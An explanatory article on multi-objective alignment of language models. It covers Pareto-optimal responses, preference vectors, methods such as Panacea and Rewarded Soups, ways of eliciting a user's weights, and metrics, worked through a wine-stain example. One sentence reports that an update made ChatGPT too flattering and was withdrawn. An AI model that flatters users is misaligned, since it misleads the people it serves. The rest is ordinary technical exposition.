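# Finding a user's preferred trade-off among Pareto-optimal language model responses when the preference vector is unknown

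## Pareto-optimal responses and the missing preference vector

The qualities people want from a language model's answer often conflict. A fuller explanation may help more but take longer to read. A frank answer about how thieves open cars may help owners protect their cars, but it may also help thieves. Multi-objective alignment is the study of how to train language models to offer a range of such trade-offs instead of one. In most of its methods, the user chooses a trade-off by supplying a preference vector, a list of weights for how much each quality counts. Researchers have built several kinds of model that change their behaviour with the vector. But many users do not know their own vector, and most of the methods leave them to find it.

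### Scores, fronts and weights

An *objective* is one quality on which a response is scored. Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour are common objectives in this research. Objectives can conflict, and *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) gives informativeness and conciseness as an example.

A *reward model* scores a response numerically on an objective. For helpfulness, researchers usually collect pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, then train a neural network to score the marked responses higher. Brevity can be scored with a formula instead. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave a response 4 points for conciseness if it had 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, and subtracted a point for every further 50 tokens, so a 100-token response scored 3.

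Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain from a shirt, and the model can produce four responses. Reward models give each response a pair of scores between 0 and 1, the first for helpfulness and the second for brevity. Response A is a full page of instructions and scores (0.9, 0.2). B is a short paragraph and scores (0.6, 0.6). C is a single sentence and scores (0.2, 0.9). D is slightly longer than B but leaves out a useful step, and it scores (0.5, 0.5).

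One response *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. B dominates D, so a user who cares only about helpfulness and brevity has no reason to choose D. None of the four responses dominates A, B or C, so these three are *Pareto-optimal*. A user who has A must give up some helpfulness to gain brevity. The *Pareto front* is the set of score combinations that the Pareto-optimal responses reach, here (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). Researchers can apply the same terms to whole models by averaging scores over many prompts. Nobody can compute the true front for language models, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, so published fronts show the best combinations that the researchers' own models reached.

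The front narrows the choice to three responses and cannot narrow it further. That takes a *preference vector*, a list of non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to one. *Linear scalarization* turns the separate scores into one by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. With two objectives a single number w, the weight on helpfulness, is enough, because brevity gets the rest:

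weighted score = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × brevity

The weighted score is then 0.2 + 0.7w for A, 0.9 − 0.7w for C, and a constant 0.6 for B. A is best when w is above 4/7 (about 0.57), C is best when w is below 3/7 (about 0.43), and B is best in between. D scores 0.5 at every weight, so it is never best.

| Response | Scores (helpfulness, brevity) | Weighted score at (0.9, 0.1) | Weighted score at (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted score at (0.1, 0.9) |
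|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| B | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The meaning of a weight depends on the scales of the scores. If the developer doubled every brevity score and changed nothing else, A would be best only for weights above 8/11 (about 0.73), and a user with a weight of 0.65 would receive B instead of A. In practice, Zhong and colleagues found that a published reward model scored on a scale five times as large as that of their own models, so they multiplied their own scores by five. A user who enters a weight of 0.65 would normally not know about such rescaling.

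### Why one default cannot suit everyone

A developer who ships one fixed behaviour has in effect chosen one vector for all users. If the default is B, the user with weights (0.9, 0.1) gets a weighted score of 0.60, where A would have given 0.83. If the default is A, that user gets 0.83, but the user with weights (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.27, where C would have given 0.83. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the conflict with children, who need a very cautious assistant, and chemists, who already know the hazards and want help. OpenAI met the same difficulty in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using the product each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

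The usual way of training language models produces a default of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people label pairs of responses by marking the better one, developers fit a single reward model to all the labels, and they then tune the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. An appendix to *Panacea* contains a proof about what this does when the labellers want different things. The proof assumes that all labellers agree on which response is more helpful and which is briefer, and that each labeller's overall judgement follows a weighted sum. They differ only in their weights. If labeller h supplies a share p(h) of the labels and puts weight λ(i, h) on objective i, then adding up everyone's weighted scores and collecting the terms for objective i gives

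trained weight on objective i = p(1) × λ(i, 1) + p(2) × λ(i, 2) + … + p(n) × λ(i, n)

Training therefore optimizes for the average of the labellers' vectors, weighted by how many labels each labeller supplied. If two labellers supply half of the labels each, one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and the other with (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5). B is best at that average, although neither labeller would have put it first. If the labeller who puts more weight on helpfulness supplied 80% of the labels, the average weight on helpfulness would be 0.74, and training would favour A, the other labeller's last choice.

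The proof assumes that training can average the labellers' true scores, but a real reward model learns only from the outcome of each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that ordinary preference learning on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, and that this can give quite different results from averaging. For example, suppose the labeller who values helpfulness supplies 65% of the labels for the four responses, every pair is equally common, and both labellers always mark the response they prefer. The average weight on helpfulness is 0.62, so averaging picks A, which scores 0.634 against 0.6 for B. In the Borda count, A wins 65% of its comparisons with each of the other three, for a total of 1.95. B wins 35% against A, 65% against C and 100% against D, for a total of 2.0, so B ranks first.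 A would win if D, a response that nobody wants, were left out of the data.

Borda count tends to favour options that many people find acceptable. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes the impression that a model gives "the safe average" partly to the arithmetic of fitting pooled labels, and only partly to deliberate safety training. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the average benefit of the Borda winner falls short of the best available by at most a factor that grows roughly with the square of how sharply labellers' choices follow their preferences. But this bound applies only to the average over all users. Whichever rule describes training better, everyone gets the same model, and the people whose weights lie far from the compromise bear most of the loss.

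### Models that accept any vector

The first methods for multi-objective RLHF combine several reward models by linear scalarization and train a separate model for each preference vector. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reinforcement learning with a simpler and more stable procedure that needed about a third of the computation, but it still trains one model per vector. Rewarded Soups (Ramé and colleagues, 2023) trains only one model per objective and blends the models' parameters in the proportions given by the vector. Later methods use a single *preference-conditioned model*, which takes the vector as an input. Panacea inserts the vector into the model's parameters. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) writes it into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reports that training this model took about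 a tenth of the computing time of training one model per vector. These methods differ in how much computation they need and how faithfully the model follows the vector, but they all take the vector as given and don't help the user work out what it should be.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion of limitations. Their model can adapt to any vector, but "it is unclear how to find the user's preference vector" that leads to the most suitable response. They suggest that, since the model can switch vectors with almost no overhead, "the user could try different ones and reach a final decision". They did not test this. In their experiments, they ran the model at evenly spaced vectors and measured the results by automatic scores, and the paper's checklist states that the work involved no research with human subjects.

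This proposal saves computation, but each trial still requires the model to write a new response and the user to read it. The number of possible trials also rises quickly with the number of objectives. When Zhong and colleagues spaced the weights 0.2 apart, they had 21 vectors to evaluate for three objectives and 126 for five. For ten objectives, they widened the spacing to 0.25 and still had 715. No user will read that many answers to one question, so the proposal can work only if a few trials are enough or if something guides the user from one trial to the next.

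Learning the preference vector while training the model is not easy. *Spectral Souping* (2026), a paper on adapting models to new users, notes that discovering a user's preference weights during reinforcement learning may require special exploration strategies and is especially hard with a limited number of adaptation steps.

### Three ways to find a setting

A *setting* is one value of the preference vector, or the slider positions or preset that represent it. The user can state the weights, a program can infer them, or the user can try several settings and keep one.

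Asking users to state the weights is simplest for a developer, because existing models already accept them, but users must then turn a wish such as "less padding" into a number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, doubt that users can do this well. In their example, someone asking for advice on a sensitive political topic would have to decide how much honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should each count. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, also argue that preferences are often implicit and that users may struggle to express them as precise numbers. Both papers use this claim to motivate their own methods, so it needs separate evidence. The effect of a misstated weight also depends on the size of the error. A user who states a helpfulness weight of 0.5 receives B instead of A, which lowers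 their weighted score by 0.02 if their true weight is 0.6 and by 0.23 if it is 0.9.

Oh and colleagues' program shows the user pairs of responses and estimates the weights from the user's choices. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network, the preference adapter, to predict the weights from the prompt alone. To make the training examples, they took responses that people had preferred in existing datasets, scored each one on every objective, and converted the scores into weights that sum to one, with the largest weight on the objective where the response scored highest. In its simplest form, this conversion turns A's scores into a weight of about 0.67 on helpfulness, which is in the range where A is best.

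However, a high score doesn't always come from a high weight. If every available response to an easy question is short, the preferred one will score well on brevity even if nobody cared about brevity. The adapter also gives the same weights to everyone who types the same prompt. It may find a sensible trade-off for the question and may well improve on a fixed default, but it cannot distinguish a user who wants A from a user who wants C.

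When users try settings for themselves, they judge responses and don't need to handle numbers. This approach also assumes the least about them. A program can recover weights from choices only if the choices roughly follow a weighted sum, whereas a user who has read A, B and C can prefer B for any reason, including one that no reward model measures. The practical difficulties are that the settings have to produce noticeably different responses, the user has to spend time reading them, and the setting that suited a question about a stain may not suit one about a diagnosis. Developers could also combine the approaches, for instance by having a program propose three or four settings and letting the user pick one.

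Several kinds of evidence can help in choosing between these approaches. Mathematical proofs establish how much comparisons or trials can reveal about a user's weights, provided that users choose in the way the proof assumes. Tests on models, usually with reward models as judges, show whether changing a setting changes the responses. Experiments with simulated users, which are programs that answer comparisons from a hidden preference vector, measure how many answers an inferring program needs. These experiments cannot show that people have such weights. For example, in Oh and colleagues' work the simulated answers come from the same reward functions and weighted sum that the inferring program uses to interpret them. Records of human judgement are better evidence on that point, since researchers can check whether one set of weights fits a person's choices and continues to fit them. User studies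 let people use the controls and offer the most direct test of Zhong and colleagues' suggestion. Products with adjustable assistants add evidence from ordinary use, where people may ignore the controls or choose a setting that pleases them but serves them badly.

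## Theory: what comparisons and trials can reveal about a user's weights

In a comparison, a user sees two responses and picks the one they prefer. If the user judges by a weighted sum, each answer rules out some possible preference vectors, so a program can narrow down the true vector without asking the user for any numbers.

### How an answer narrows the weights

The wine-stain responses have these scores for helpfulness and brevity, in that order: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9). At the start, the weight on helpfulness, w, could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a user prefers B to A, w must be below 4/7, the point where A overtakes B. If the same user prefers B to C, w must also be above 3/7. These two comparisons shrink the range to a seventh of its original width.

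B is best for every w between 3/7 and 4/7, so no further answer about these three responses could change the choice. The program therefore doesn't also need to ask about A and C, whose weighted scores cross at w = 1/2. The remaining uncertainty about w may matter for the next prompt, though. If the weighted scores of two good answers to that prompt cross at w = 1/2, the program still can't determine which one the user wants.

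Everyone who judges by these two scores prefers B to D, which scored (0.5, 0.5), so the program learns nothing about w by asking a user to compare them. But a dominated response can still be useful in a question. A and D cross at 3/7, as B and C do, so the program learns exactly as much from either comparison.

The same geometry holds for any number of objectives. A user prefers response x to response y when

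λ(1) × [x(1) − y(1)] + λ(2) × [x(2) − y(2)] + … + λ(m) × [x(m) − y(m)] > 0

where λ(i) is the user's weight on objective i, and x(i) and y(i) are the two responses' scores on it. The vectors that make the left side exactly zero form a boundary. With two objectives the boundary is a point on a line, with three it is a straight line across a triangle, and with more it is a flat surface called a hyperplane. Each answer keeps the vectors on one side and discards the rest.

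The best question cuts the remaining region in half. With two objectives, seven such answers would locate w within 1/128. Each question needs a pair of responses whose weighted scores are equal at the midpoint of the remaining range. The four stain responses make six pairs, but their scores cross only at 3/7, 1/2 and 4/7. A preference-conditioned model can write new responses, but nobody can set their exact scores. Halving also requires a user who never makes mistakes. Mistakes are most likely when the two responses have nearly equal weighted scores, and a program that permanently discards half the range after each answer cannot recover from one.

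### How many comparisons a program needs

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on the number of comparisons. The user compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. For a language model, a policy is the model's whole behaviour at one setting. The program has each policy's average score on each of k objectives, and the user judges policies by a weighted sum of those averages. If the weighted sums of two policies differ by at most a small amount ε, the user calls the policies indistinguishable.

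The algorithm begins with the policies that do best on each single objective. The user compares these, and the program keeps the winner as a benchmark. Without the user's help, it then computes a set of other policies whose scores differ from the benchmark's in independent ways. An ordinary comparison shows which of two policies the user prefers but not by how much. To measure that, the program mixes the better policy, the benchmark, with a "do nothing" option that scores zero on every objective. The mixture uses the benchmark with probability α, and the program adjusts α until the user cannot tell whether the mixture or the other policy is better. The values of α give a set of linear equations whose solution estimates the user's weights.

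Suppose a user has w = 0.6 and an ε of 0.02. A is worth 0.62 to this user and C is worth 0.48, so A becomes the benchmark. The program then offers a choice between C and a gamble that gives A half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.31, so the user takes C. When the program raises the chance of A to 75%, the gamble is worth 0.465, which this user cannot distinguish from 0.48. After these three comparisons, the program solves 0.75 × (0.2 + 0.7w) = 0.9 − 0.7w and gets w ≈ 0.61, which is close enough to choose correctly between A, B and C.

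In general, the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to k log(k/ε), so doubling the number of objectives slightly more than doubles this upper bound. The guarantee on the user's loss is weaker. In the better of two versions, the loss is at most a constant times k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3), so halving the bound requires a user eight times as discerning. For two objectives and an ε of 0.02, this expression is about 1.2 before the unspecified constant, which is more than the whole range of scores in the stain example. The theorem therefore describes how the loss shrinks but doesn't guarantee a small loss for any particular user. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better dependence on ε is possible.

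The assumptions also fit language models imperfectly. In a chatbot, the "do nothing" option would be an empty reply, as the paper suggests, but a reward model for brevity would give an empty reply the top score instead of zero. In the paper's example of choosing coffee beans, the program can simply dilute coffee with water, but text has no equivalent. The algorithm must also find the best policy for some vectors with negative weights, while the steerable models described earlier accept only non-negative ones. Oh and colleagues prove convergence theorems for their program AMPLe, which compares ordinary responses instead of gambles. Whether real users have fixed weights for either program to find is an empirical question.

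### Learning from ratings

A program can also learn the weights while the user works, without a separate round of questions. Researchers study this as a *bandit problem*, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a result only for that option. For a steerable language model, the options could be its settings. *Regret* is the total value the user loses when the program picks options other than their best one.

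Cao, Shi and Shroff prove in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization* that if at least two options are Pareto-optimal, a program that ignores preferences will give some users regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In the stain example, B is Pareto-optimal, but a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) who always gets B suffers regret of 0.23 per answer, or 230 over 1,000 answers.

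A program that learns the weights can do much better. In the harder case that Cao and colleagues study, the program has no access to the weights. After each round it receives the option's score on each of D objectives and the user's overall rating, as in a hotel survey that covers price, location and the stay as a whole. The weights may vary at random from round to round around a fixed average. Total regret over T rounds then grows roughly as D√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four times as many rounds, total regret about doubles, so the average loss per round about halves.

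In this setting, the best options can be poor sources of information because the random variation in the weights is multiplied by the scores, which makes the overall ratings of high-scoring options noisier. In one illustration, the true average weights were (0.5, 0.5), and a simple regression was fitted to 80 ratings of a single option. The regression gave an estimate of (0.44, 0.57) when the option scored about 0.2 on both objectives, and (0.23, 0.77) when it scored about 0.8 on both. The algorithm therefore gives ratings of high-scoring options less influence, and it sometimes picks an option because its rating will be informative. A user would occasionally receive a worse answer so that later ones can be better.

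If the user reveals their weights after each choice, regret grows only as log T, and errors in estimating the weights add at most a constant. The paper gives the example of someone who receives a film recommendation and then says they prefer visually stunning films. This feedback is useful, but the theorem requires a numerical vector.

The simulations that accompany the theorems ran for 5,000 rounds, and the hidden-weights test had eight objectives. Few people would rate thousands of answers on eight qualities. A reward model could supply the separate scores, so the user would only have to give the overall rating, but any error in the reward model would then affect the estimated weights.

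### Weights depend on the reward scales

All of these results treat the scores as given, but rescaling them changes what a weight means, as the doubled brevity scores showed earlier. An adjusted vector can cancel the change. If the developer doubles every helpfulness score, a vector of (1/2, 1/2) has to become (1/3, 2/3) to keep the same ranking of responses, because a third of a doubled score counts as much as two-thirds of an unchanged one. In general, if the developer multiplies the helpfulness scores by c, the equivalent weight on helpfulness is

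new w = w / (w + c × (1 − w))

A program that infers weights from comparisons makes this adjustment automatically. The user still prefers the same responses, so the program infers 1/3 from the new scores. But an inferred vector is valid only for the reward models whose scores were used to infer it. If the developer replaces one of them, the old vector may no longer fit, and rescaling a weight will seldom correct it, because a new neural network's scores are rarely a constant multiple of the old one's.

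*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents preferences in a way that depends less on scale. It takes the highest and lowest score on each objective in a dataset, then draws a line from the ideal point, which has the highest score on every objective, through a compromise point. The user's weight on each objective sets how far the compromise point lies from the lowest score towards the highest. For an equal weighting of the stain responses, the line runs from (0.9, 0.9) through (0.55, 0.55) and passes through B. If the developer doubles the helpfulness scores, the line stretches with them and still passes through B. The method still depends partly on scale, because it chooses training examples by their ordinary distance from the line and because one extreme score in the dataset would move the line for everyone.

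### Responses that no weight selects

A more serious limit of linear weights is that they can miss good responses. Suppose B had scored only (0.5, 0.5), and ignore D. B would still be Pareto-optimal, because A is worse on brevity and C is worse on helpfulness. But B's weighted score would be 0.5 at every weight, while the better of A and C always scores at least 0.55, so no preference vector would select B.

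A user might still want B, for example because they judge a response by its worst score, which is 0.5 for B and 0.2 for A and C. If a program asks this user to compare the responses, their preference for B over A implies that w is below 3/7, and their preference for B over C implies that w is above 4/7. No number satisfies both conditions, so two honest answers eliminate every possible vector. A program that allows for mistakes would probably treat one of the answers as noise, settle on some weight and deliver A or C, both of which the user has rejected.

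Gu and colleagues make this objection to linear weights in general, noting that when the front bends inwards, only its endpoints can get the highest weighted score. They add that a weighted sum can give very different responses the same score. At equal weights, A and C both score 0.55, so a developer who selects training examples by weighted score would mix full-page answers with single sentences.

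Zhong and colleagues, however, prove in *Panacea* that linear weights can recover the entire front. The results are compatible because the front in *Panacea* consists of a model's average scores, not the scores of individual responses. The proof's central step combines two policies at random. A model that gives A half the time and C half the time has average scores of (0.55, 0.55), which beats B's (0.5, 0.5) on both objectives. B is therefore not on the front of average scores, so linear weights can recover that front without selecting B. The theorem also assumes that the model can produce any distribution of responses and is fully optimized for every preference vector.

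A user who reads only one response gets either A or C, and neither resembles the balanced answer that the averages describe. Equal weights also give no reason to prefer an even mixture, since A, C and every gamble between them have the same weighted score of 0.55.

Other ways of combining scores can select the missing response. Zhong and colleagues also trained models with the Tchebycheff function, which multiplies each score's shortfall from an ideal value by its weight and takes the largest result. The best response is the one for which this result is smallest. With an ideal of 0.9 on both objectives and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.35 for A and for C but 0.2 for B, so B wins. The user still has to supply weights, which mean something different from those in a weighted sum. A program that infers weights from comparisons would need to know which rule the user follows,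 or test several.

In practice, a setting fixes the probabilities of responses and not the response itself. Under RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the appendix to *Panacea* gives the ideal probability of each response:

probability of a response ∝ probability under the starting model × exp(weighted score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A, C and the weaker B, and β is 0.1. At equal weights, the trained model gives A 38% of the time, C 38% of the time and B 23% of the time. The user who wants B may therefore get it by luck, and a user who tries this setting once may see any of the three.

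### The cost of trying settings

The numbers of vectors that Zhong and colleagues evaluated, 21 for three objectives and 126 for five, follow from a general formula. If the weights move in steps of 1/H, choosing a setting means dividing H equal units among m objectives, and the number of ways to do so is

C(H + m − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table compares this number with the fewest answers that could identify one setting. Each answer to an either-or question can at best halve the possibilities.

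| Objectives | Settings in steps of 0.2 | Settings in steps of 0.1 | Fewest either-or answers for steps of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 66 | 5 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,001 | 7 |
| 10 | 2,002 | 92,378 | 11 |

At 30 seconds per response, a user would need almost 17 hours to read one answer from each of the 2,002 settings. Eleven comparisons would take a few minutes, but they would be enough only if every question split the remaining possibilities evenly and the user made no mistakes. This time saving is the main theoretical advantage of comparisons over unguided trials.

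Even a choice between two settings can go wrong, because each response is partly a matter of luck. Suppose the average response at setting X is better for the user than the average response at setting Y, and the gap is half the standard deviation of a single response, the usual measure of how much responses at one setting vary. Suppose also that values at both settings follow a normal distribution with the same spread, that the responses are independent, and that the user judges each one accurately. If the user reads n responses from each setting and compares the averages, the probability of choosing the worse setting is

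P(wrong) = Φ(−d × √(n/2))

where d is the gap in standard deviations, here 0.5, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one response from each setting, the user chooses wrongly 36% of the time. To bring this down to 5%, they must read about 22 responses from each, or 44 in all.

The required number of responses is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the gap is a full standard deviation, 6 responses from each setting are enough, and if it is a quarter of one, the user needs about 87 from each. Finer steps therefore add work, both by creating more settings and by making neighbouring settings harder to tell apart. But confusing two close neighbours does the user little harm. The problem matters when the user wants to save a setting for future questions, since someone who needs only one answer can keep whichever response they like best.

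Shao and colleagues faced the same difficulty with policies. One policy might produce good and bad results at random while another always produces mediocre ones, and comparing a single result from each would not show which policy the user prefers. A random sample can also miss rare events, such as car crashes, that matter greatly to some users. They therefore described each policy by at most k + 1 examples for k objectives, and gave each example a percentage so that the weighted average of the examples' scores exactly equals the policy's average. For two objectives, three examples are enough, where random sampling might take dozens.

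But the examples match the policy only on the scores that the program measures, and users may react to more than the averages. In the paper's illustration, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, but a traveller with a flight to catch may sensibly take the subway. A chatbot setting that is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous poses the same problem.

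### Offering a short list

A program can spare the user most of the trials by choosing which options to show. In *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) first generate many options along the Pareto front, then reduce them to a short list that works well whatever the user's weights are. For each possible weight vector, they divide the value of the best option on the list by the value of the best option available, and they look for the list whose lowest ratio is highest.

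For the original stain responses and ordinary weighted sums, the best list of one is B. Its lowest ratio is 0.67, for a user who cares only about helpfulness or only about brevity. The best list of two is A and C. Its lowest ratio is 0.92, for a user with equal weights, who gets 0.55 instead of the 0.6 that B would give. The obvious procedure of adding one option at a time fails here because it starts with B and so never finds this pair. Its lowest ratio is still 0.67 after it adds either A or C. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm called SATURATE, which allows a somewhat longer list and guarantees that its lowest ratio is at least as good as that of the best list of the intended length.

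They tested the method on engineering designs, radiation treatment plans for cervical cancer, and a language model balancing conciseness against informativeness. They report that, in all but the radiation case, five options captured over 99% of the value of the full set. This suggests that a user may lose very little by seeing five well-chosen settings instead of dozens. Sampling noise should also matter less with a short list, since well-spread options tend to differ more in value than neighbours on a fine grid.

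But the 99% figure comes from simulated preferences, and it depends on bounds that the user supplies in advance. For each objective, the user states a hard bound, below which an option is unacceptable, and a soft bound, above which further improvement matters less and less. The experiments drew the hidden weights from a distribution built around those bounds. Doctors who plan radiation treatment already think in targets and limits for each organ. A chatbot user can easily set a limit of 200 words, but a minimum helpfulness score of 0.6 means nothing to someone who has never seen the reward model's scores, so bounds on such objectives may be as hard to state as weights.

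In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2026) developed a follow-up that adjusts the list as the user responds and searches for valuable options the user may have overlooked. It combines a short list with inference, so the user doesn't have to get the bounds right at the start.

### When to ask and when to infer

Every question takes the user's time, so a good guess is sometimes better. Park, Donahue and Raghavan model this choice in *When to Ask a Question* (FORC 2026). Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each of a user's preferences differs from the group's pattern with probability p. The system asks about k preferences and guesses the rest from what it knows about the population. The user's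 benefit is n minus the total number of questions and wrong guesses.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are equally large and p is 10%. If the system asks nothing, it gets half of the preferences wrong, for a benefit of 5. After one question, it can guess each remaining preference correctly 82% of the time, and the benefit rises to 7.38. A second question lowers the benefit to 6.56, because the system learns nothing about the user's group from two answers that disagree, and too little more from two that agree to make up for it. If p is 40%, the system can infer so little about the other preferences from one answer that it is best not to ask.

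If instead 90% of users belong to the majority and p is again 10%, the system does best on average by asking nothing and assuming that everyone has majority tastes. The average benefit is then 8.2, but majority users get 9 and minority users get only 1. Liu and colleagues' preference adapter, which infers weights from the prompt alone, could fail unusual users in a similar way. Chen and colleagues' short lists offer more protection, because their worst-case rule gives a rare preference vector as much importance as a common one.

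Park and colleagues also examine what happens when the designer gives extra weight to the users who fare worst. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and subtracting 0.3 of the value of a correct guess for each question. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit. When the designer was strongly averse to inequality, the best number rose to nine, and with a still stronger aversion it was best to ask about all ten kinds.

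More concern for the worst-off does not always call for more questions. In the theoretical model, each question lowers a user's benefit by as much as a correct guess raises it, so a user who answers every question has a benefit of zero. As the aversion to inequality becomes extreme, the best number of questions can fall back to zero. In the sushi test, each question lowered the benefit by less, and a user who answered all ten still had a benefit of 7. How many questions an assistant should ask therefore depends heavily on how much users dislike answering them. The model assumes that all users dislike questions equally, although Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden varies across people and questions.

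## Tests on models: whether changing the setting gives a real choice

For trials to work, each setting must change the response in the way its label suggests. But even a model that follows every weight perfectly can offer little variety. Suppose a slider raises the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the model always gives the wine-stain response that is best at that weight. The user gets the single sentence (C) from 0 to 0.4, the short paragraph (B) at 0.5, and the full page (A) from 0.6 to 1. The eleven settings yield only three responses, and moving the slider from 0.7 to 0.9 changes nothing. As Lee and colleagues note, researchers have known since the 1990s that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced trade-offs.

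Changing the preference vector in a real model can have no effect, have an effect only near the ends of the slider, or change a quality that the label doesn't mention. To check for these problems, researchers run the model at many settings and score its responses on each objective.

### How Panacea uses the vector

Each layer of a language model contains matrices, which are large tables of numbers that transform the text's internal representation. Retraining them all for every preference vector would take far too much computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it leaves each original matrix unchanged and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices. But even a small LoRA correction to a model with 7 billion parameters contains nearly 20 million numbers, which Zhong and colleagues judged too many to generate from each preference vector.

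Panacea therefore writes the correction in a form borrowed from singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern picks out one feature of a layer's input and adds one feature to its output. A single number, the singular value, sets the pattern's strength. Panacea has eight general patterns, plus one for each objective. With helpfulness and brevity as the objectives, each matrix becomes

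new matrix = original + σ(1)P(1) + … + σ(8)P(8) + s × w × P(helpful) + s × (1 − w) × P(brief)

where P is a pattern, σ is its learned singular value, w is the user's weight on helpfulness, and s is a scaling factor that training sets separately for each matrix. The eight general patterns apply at every setting, and the user's weights control the other two. If s is 0.01, a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) gets a strength of 0.009 for the helpfulness pattern and 0.001 for the brevity pattern.

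The scaling factor is necessary because most of the learned singular values were between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.9 would dominate them. When Zhong and colleagues used a fixed factor instead of the learned ones, the Pareto front was much worse at every value they tried.

At each training step, the program draws a random preference vector and copies it into every layer. It then scores the model on each objective, combines the scores using the vector, and adjusts the patterns, the singular values and the scaling factors to raise the combined score. It oversamples vectors that put all the weight on one objective, so that each pattern learns its own objective well. After training, a developer can change the trade-off by overwriting one number per objective in each matrix.

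### Averaging separate models

Rewarded Soups instead blends its single-objective models, all trained from the same starting model:

parameters at w = w × helpfulness model + (1 − w) × brevity model

Both methods use a weighted blend of model parameters and differ mainly in which blends they train. Panacea trains its patterns together under many mixtures of weights. Rewarded Soups trains only at the two ends of the slider and assumes that averaging two good models gives a good compromise, which Zhong and colleagues argue is not guaranteed. However, a developer can add an objective to Rewarded Soups by training one more model, whereas Panacea would need retraining.

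### Panacea's tests

To test helpfulness against harmlessness, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of two early Llama models with 7 billion parameters. They didn't use the released chat models because those had gone through extensive safety training and were hard to steer towards answering hazardous requests. A slider added to a finished commercial assistant may therefore have less effect than the same slider did in these experiments.

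Researchers ran Panacea at 11 settings, spaced 0.1 apart, and used reward models to score the responses on each objective. They also published the responses to one question, about how thieves steal cars, at five settings. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refused. With a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness, it described car theft in general terms. At 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the responses opened with almost the same list of methods, and the main difference was that the last two added advice on prevention. In this example, changing the setting gives a user a real choice near the harmless end of the range, but much less of one near the helpful end.

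The researchers compared whole fronts using *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the score space a set of results dominates, starting from a fixed poor result called the reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), the stain responses A, B and C together dominate an area of 0.48. Removing B reduces the area to 0.32. Adding D to all three changes nothing, because B already dominates it. A near-copy of B would add almost nothing, but it wouldn't lower the hypervolume, so a set with ten near-copies scores about as well as a set with one.

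*Spacing* is meant to measure how evenly the results are spread. It is the standard deviation of the distances from each result to its nearest neighbour, so lower is better. A and C each lie 0.5 from B, which gives a perfect spacing of 0. But three identical responses would also score 0, because all the distances would be equal, so a good spacing score doesn't prove that the user has different responses to choose from.

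| Test | Hypervolume, Rewarded Soups | Hypervolume, Panacea | Spacing, Rewarded Soups | Spacing, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 1) | 517 | 915 | 330 | 207 |
| Helpful, harmless (Llama 2) | 519 | 840 | 90 | 276 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | 13,519 | 17,097 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Chat, 3 objectives | 0.29 | 0.50 | 6.37 | 2.13 |
| Chat, 4 objectives | 0.14 | 0.38 | 5.06 | 2.17 |
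| Chat, 5 objectives | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.91 | 2.28 |
| Chat, 10 objectives | 0.01 | 0.12 | 3.94 | 2.19 |

Panacea had the larger hypervolume in every row. The test with conciseness shows the weakness of spacing as a measure. In Zhong and colleagues' plot, most of the Rewarded Soups settings bunched together in one corner, while Panacea's spread across the front. A user trying the bunched settings would mostly read near-duplicates, yet Rewarded Soups scored slightly better than Panacea on spacing.

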